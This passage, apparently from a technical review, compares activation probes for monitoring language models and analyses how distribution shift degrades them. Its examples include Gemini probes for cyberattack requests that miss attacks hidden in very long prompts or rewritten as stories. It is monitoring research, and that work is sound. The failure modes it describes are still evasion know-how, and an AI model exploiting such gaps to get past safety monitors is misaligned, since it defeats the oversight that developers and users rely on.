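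SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. A latent for question marks separated the classes well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this and other differences in format before the comparison, and these corrections probably helped the ordinary probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws more simply, by looking at the tokens that an ordinary probe scored highest in a large body of text.

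### Replies to the negative results

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, reached the opposite conclusion at OpenAI. SAE probes did better than probes on GPT-4o's raw activations on tasks such as detecting harassment and wrong answers. Their SAE had 512,000 latents and further training on chat data, so a better dictionary may explain the difference. A weaker baseline may also explain it, because their raw-activation probes read the last token or took each dimension's maximum over the text, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that the maximum works poorly for raw activations. Tillman and Mossing do not describe using an attention probe.

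*Stop Probing, Start Coding* accepts that SAE probes do badly but attributes this to how SAEs learn, not to sparse coding itself. The paper tests dictionary learning with per-sample inference on eight text-classification datasets, training the same kind of classifier on each method's output.

| Method | Accuracy on Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy on Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learning with per-sample inference | 95.79% | 92.38% |
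| SAE | 94.63% | 92.21% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% | 92.21% |

On Gemma-2-2B, per-sample inference beat the SAE on all eight datasets and made 22 per cent fewer errors. This supports the claim that SAEs lose something that sparse coding can keep. But the two methods differed in both dictionary and inference, so the result doesn't show which difference led to fewer errors.

Per-sample inference beat raw activations by only 0.17 percentage points, or 4 per cent fewer errors. It won on six of the eight datasets, but if the methods were equally good, one of them would still win at least six about 29 per cent of the time. The standard errors are only 0.04 to 0.06 points, but they come from three seeds and may not include the variation due to the choice of test texts. The Pythia tests used 1,000 texts per dataset. If the Gemma tests did too, the lead is about 14 of 8,000 predictions. If, for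 example, exactly one of the two methods was right on 160 of those texts, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 predictions.

The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens for 2,048 latents, or about 24 per latent, compared with the roughly 1,200 per latent that sufficed in the scaling study by Koriagin and colleagues. The classifiers had plenty of labels, with 4,000 training examples for each dataset, so these experiments don't test whether a better dictionary helps when labels are scarce. They also don't test new combinations of features, where per-sample inference had its clearest advantage on synthetic data, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

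### Separating shift from the other errors

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things that a probe can learn from its training set: noise, spurious correlations and true signal. More data from the same distribution removes noise, which is specific to the sample, but reinforces spurious correlations, which hold throughout that distribution and fail elsewhere.

The learning-theory split can be adapted to make the same distinction. Let h be the trained probe, g the best probe of its kind for the training distribution, and g′ the best for the new distribution. With E′ as the expected error on the new distribution,

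E′(h) = E′(g′) + [E′(g) − E′(g′)] + [E′(h) − E′(g)].

The first term is the lowest error that this kind of probe can reach on the new data, the second is the error added by the shift from the old data to the new, and the third is estimation error. The second term can't be negative, but the third can, because an imperfect fit to the old data may happen to suit the new data better.

Training the same kind of probe on the new distribution gives an estimate of E′(g′). Training on increasing amounts of data from the old distribution shows where the error levels off, which gives an estimate of E′(g). Checkervarty did both, with synthetic conversations as the old distribution and the test sets as the new one. The table divides the shortfall from a perfect AUROC for probes trained on 80 synthetic conversations. Its figures are calculated from Checkervarty's averages over four generating models, using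 the results for 590 conversations in place of the level where the error stops falling.

| Concept | AUROC with 80 examples | Shortfall when trained on the test distribution | Cost of shift | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.917 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Harmful reply | 0.862 | 0.016 | 0.093 | 0.029 |
| Instruction followed | 0.706 | 0.020 | 0.140 | 0.134 |

Approximation error is at most about 0.02 for all three concepts, although in theory linear reading is severely limited when a decoder must read every feature at once. Shift is the largest part of the error in each row. For instruction-following, some of the error attributed to shift is estimation error, because two of the four curves were still rising at 590 examples. However, Checkervarty used real labelled conversations to decide when to stop training, so someone without such data might see more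 error from shift.

More synthetic examples would not close this gap. Even when the synthetic examples were of the same kind as the test, AUROC levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, while real examples of that kind raised it to 0.99 or above. When a language model wrote the generating prompts after seeing real samples, the synthetic examples were better and the final AUROC rose by up to 0.23, but the half-gain size hardly changed.

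Prompt length can cause an even larger shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88 per cent of attacks hidden in very long ones. The same kind of probe missed 1.3 per cent when its training included long prompts, so approximation error did not cause the earlier misses.

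Length alone can do this when a probe averages over tokens. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens, each with a score of 1, and all other tokens score 0. The average is 0.1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 0.0001 in a prompt of a million, far below any threshold that suits short prompts. The averaging probe in the study missed 99 per cent of the long attacks.

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so Kramár and colleagues also changed the probe to average within windows of ten tokens and take the highest average. Trained only on short prompts, this version missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of long harmless prompts. Long prompts no longer diluted the signal, but the probe still had difficulty with other shifts in the data, and missed 42 per cent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

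A few labelled examples from the new distribution can also reduce the drop in performance caused by distribution shift. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding only 32 examples from the target data to the synthetic training set improved the probes. With 256 target examples, probes trained on both kinds of data still did better than probes trained on the target examples alone.
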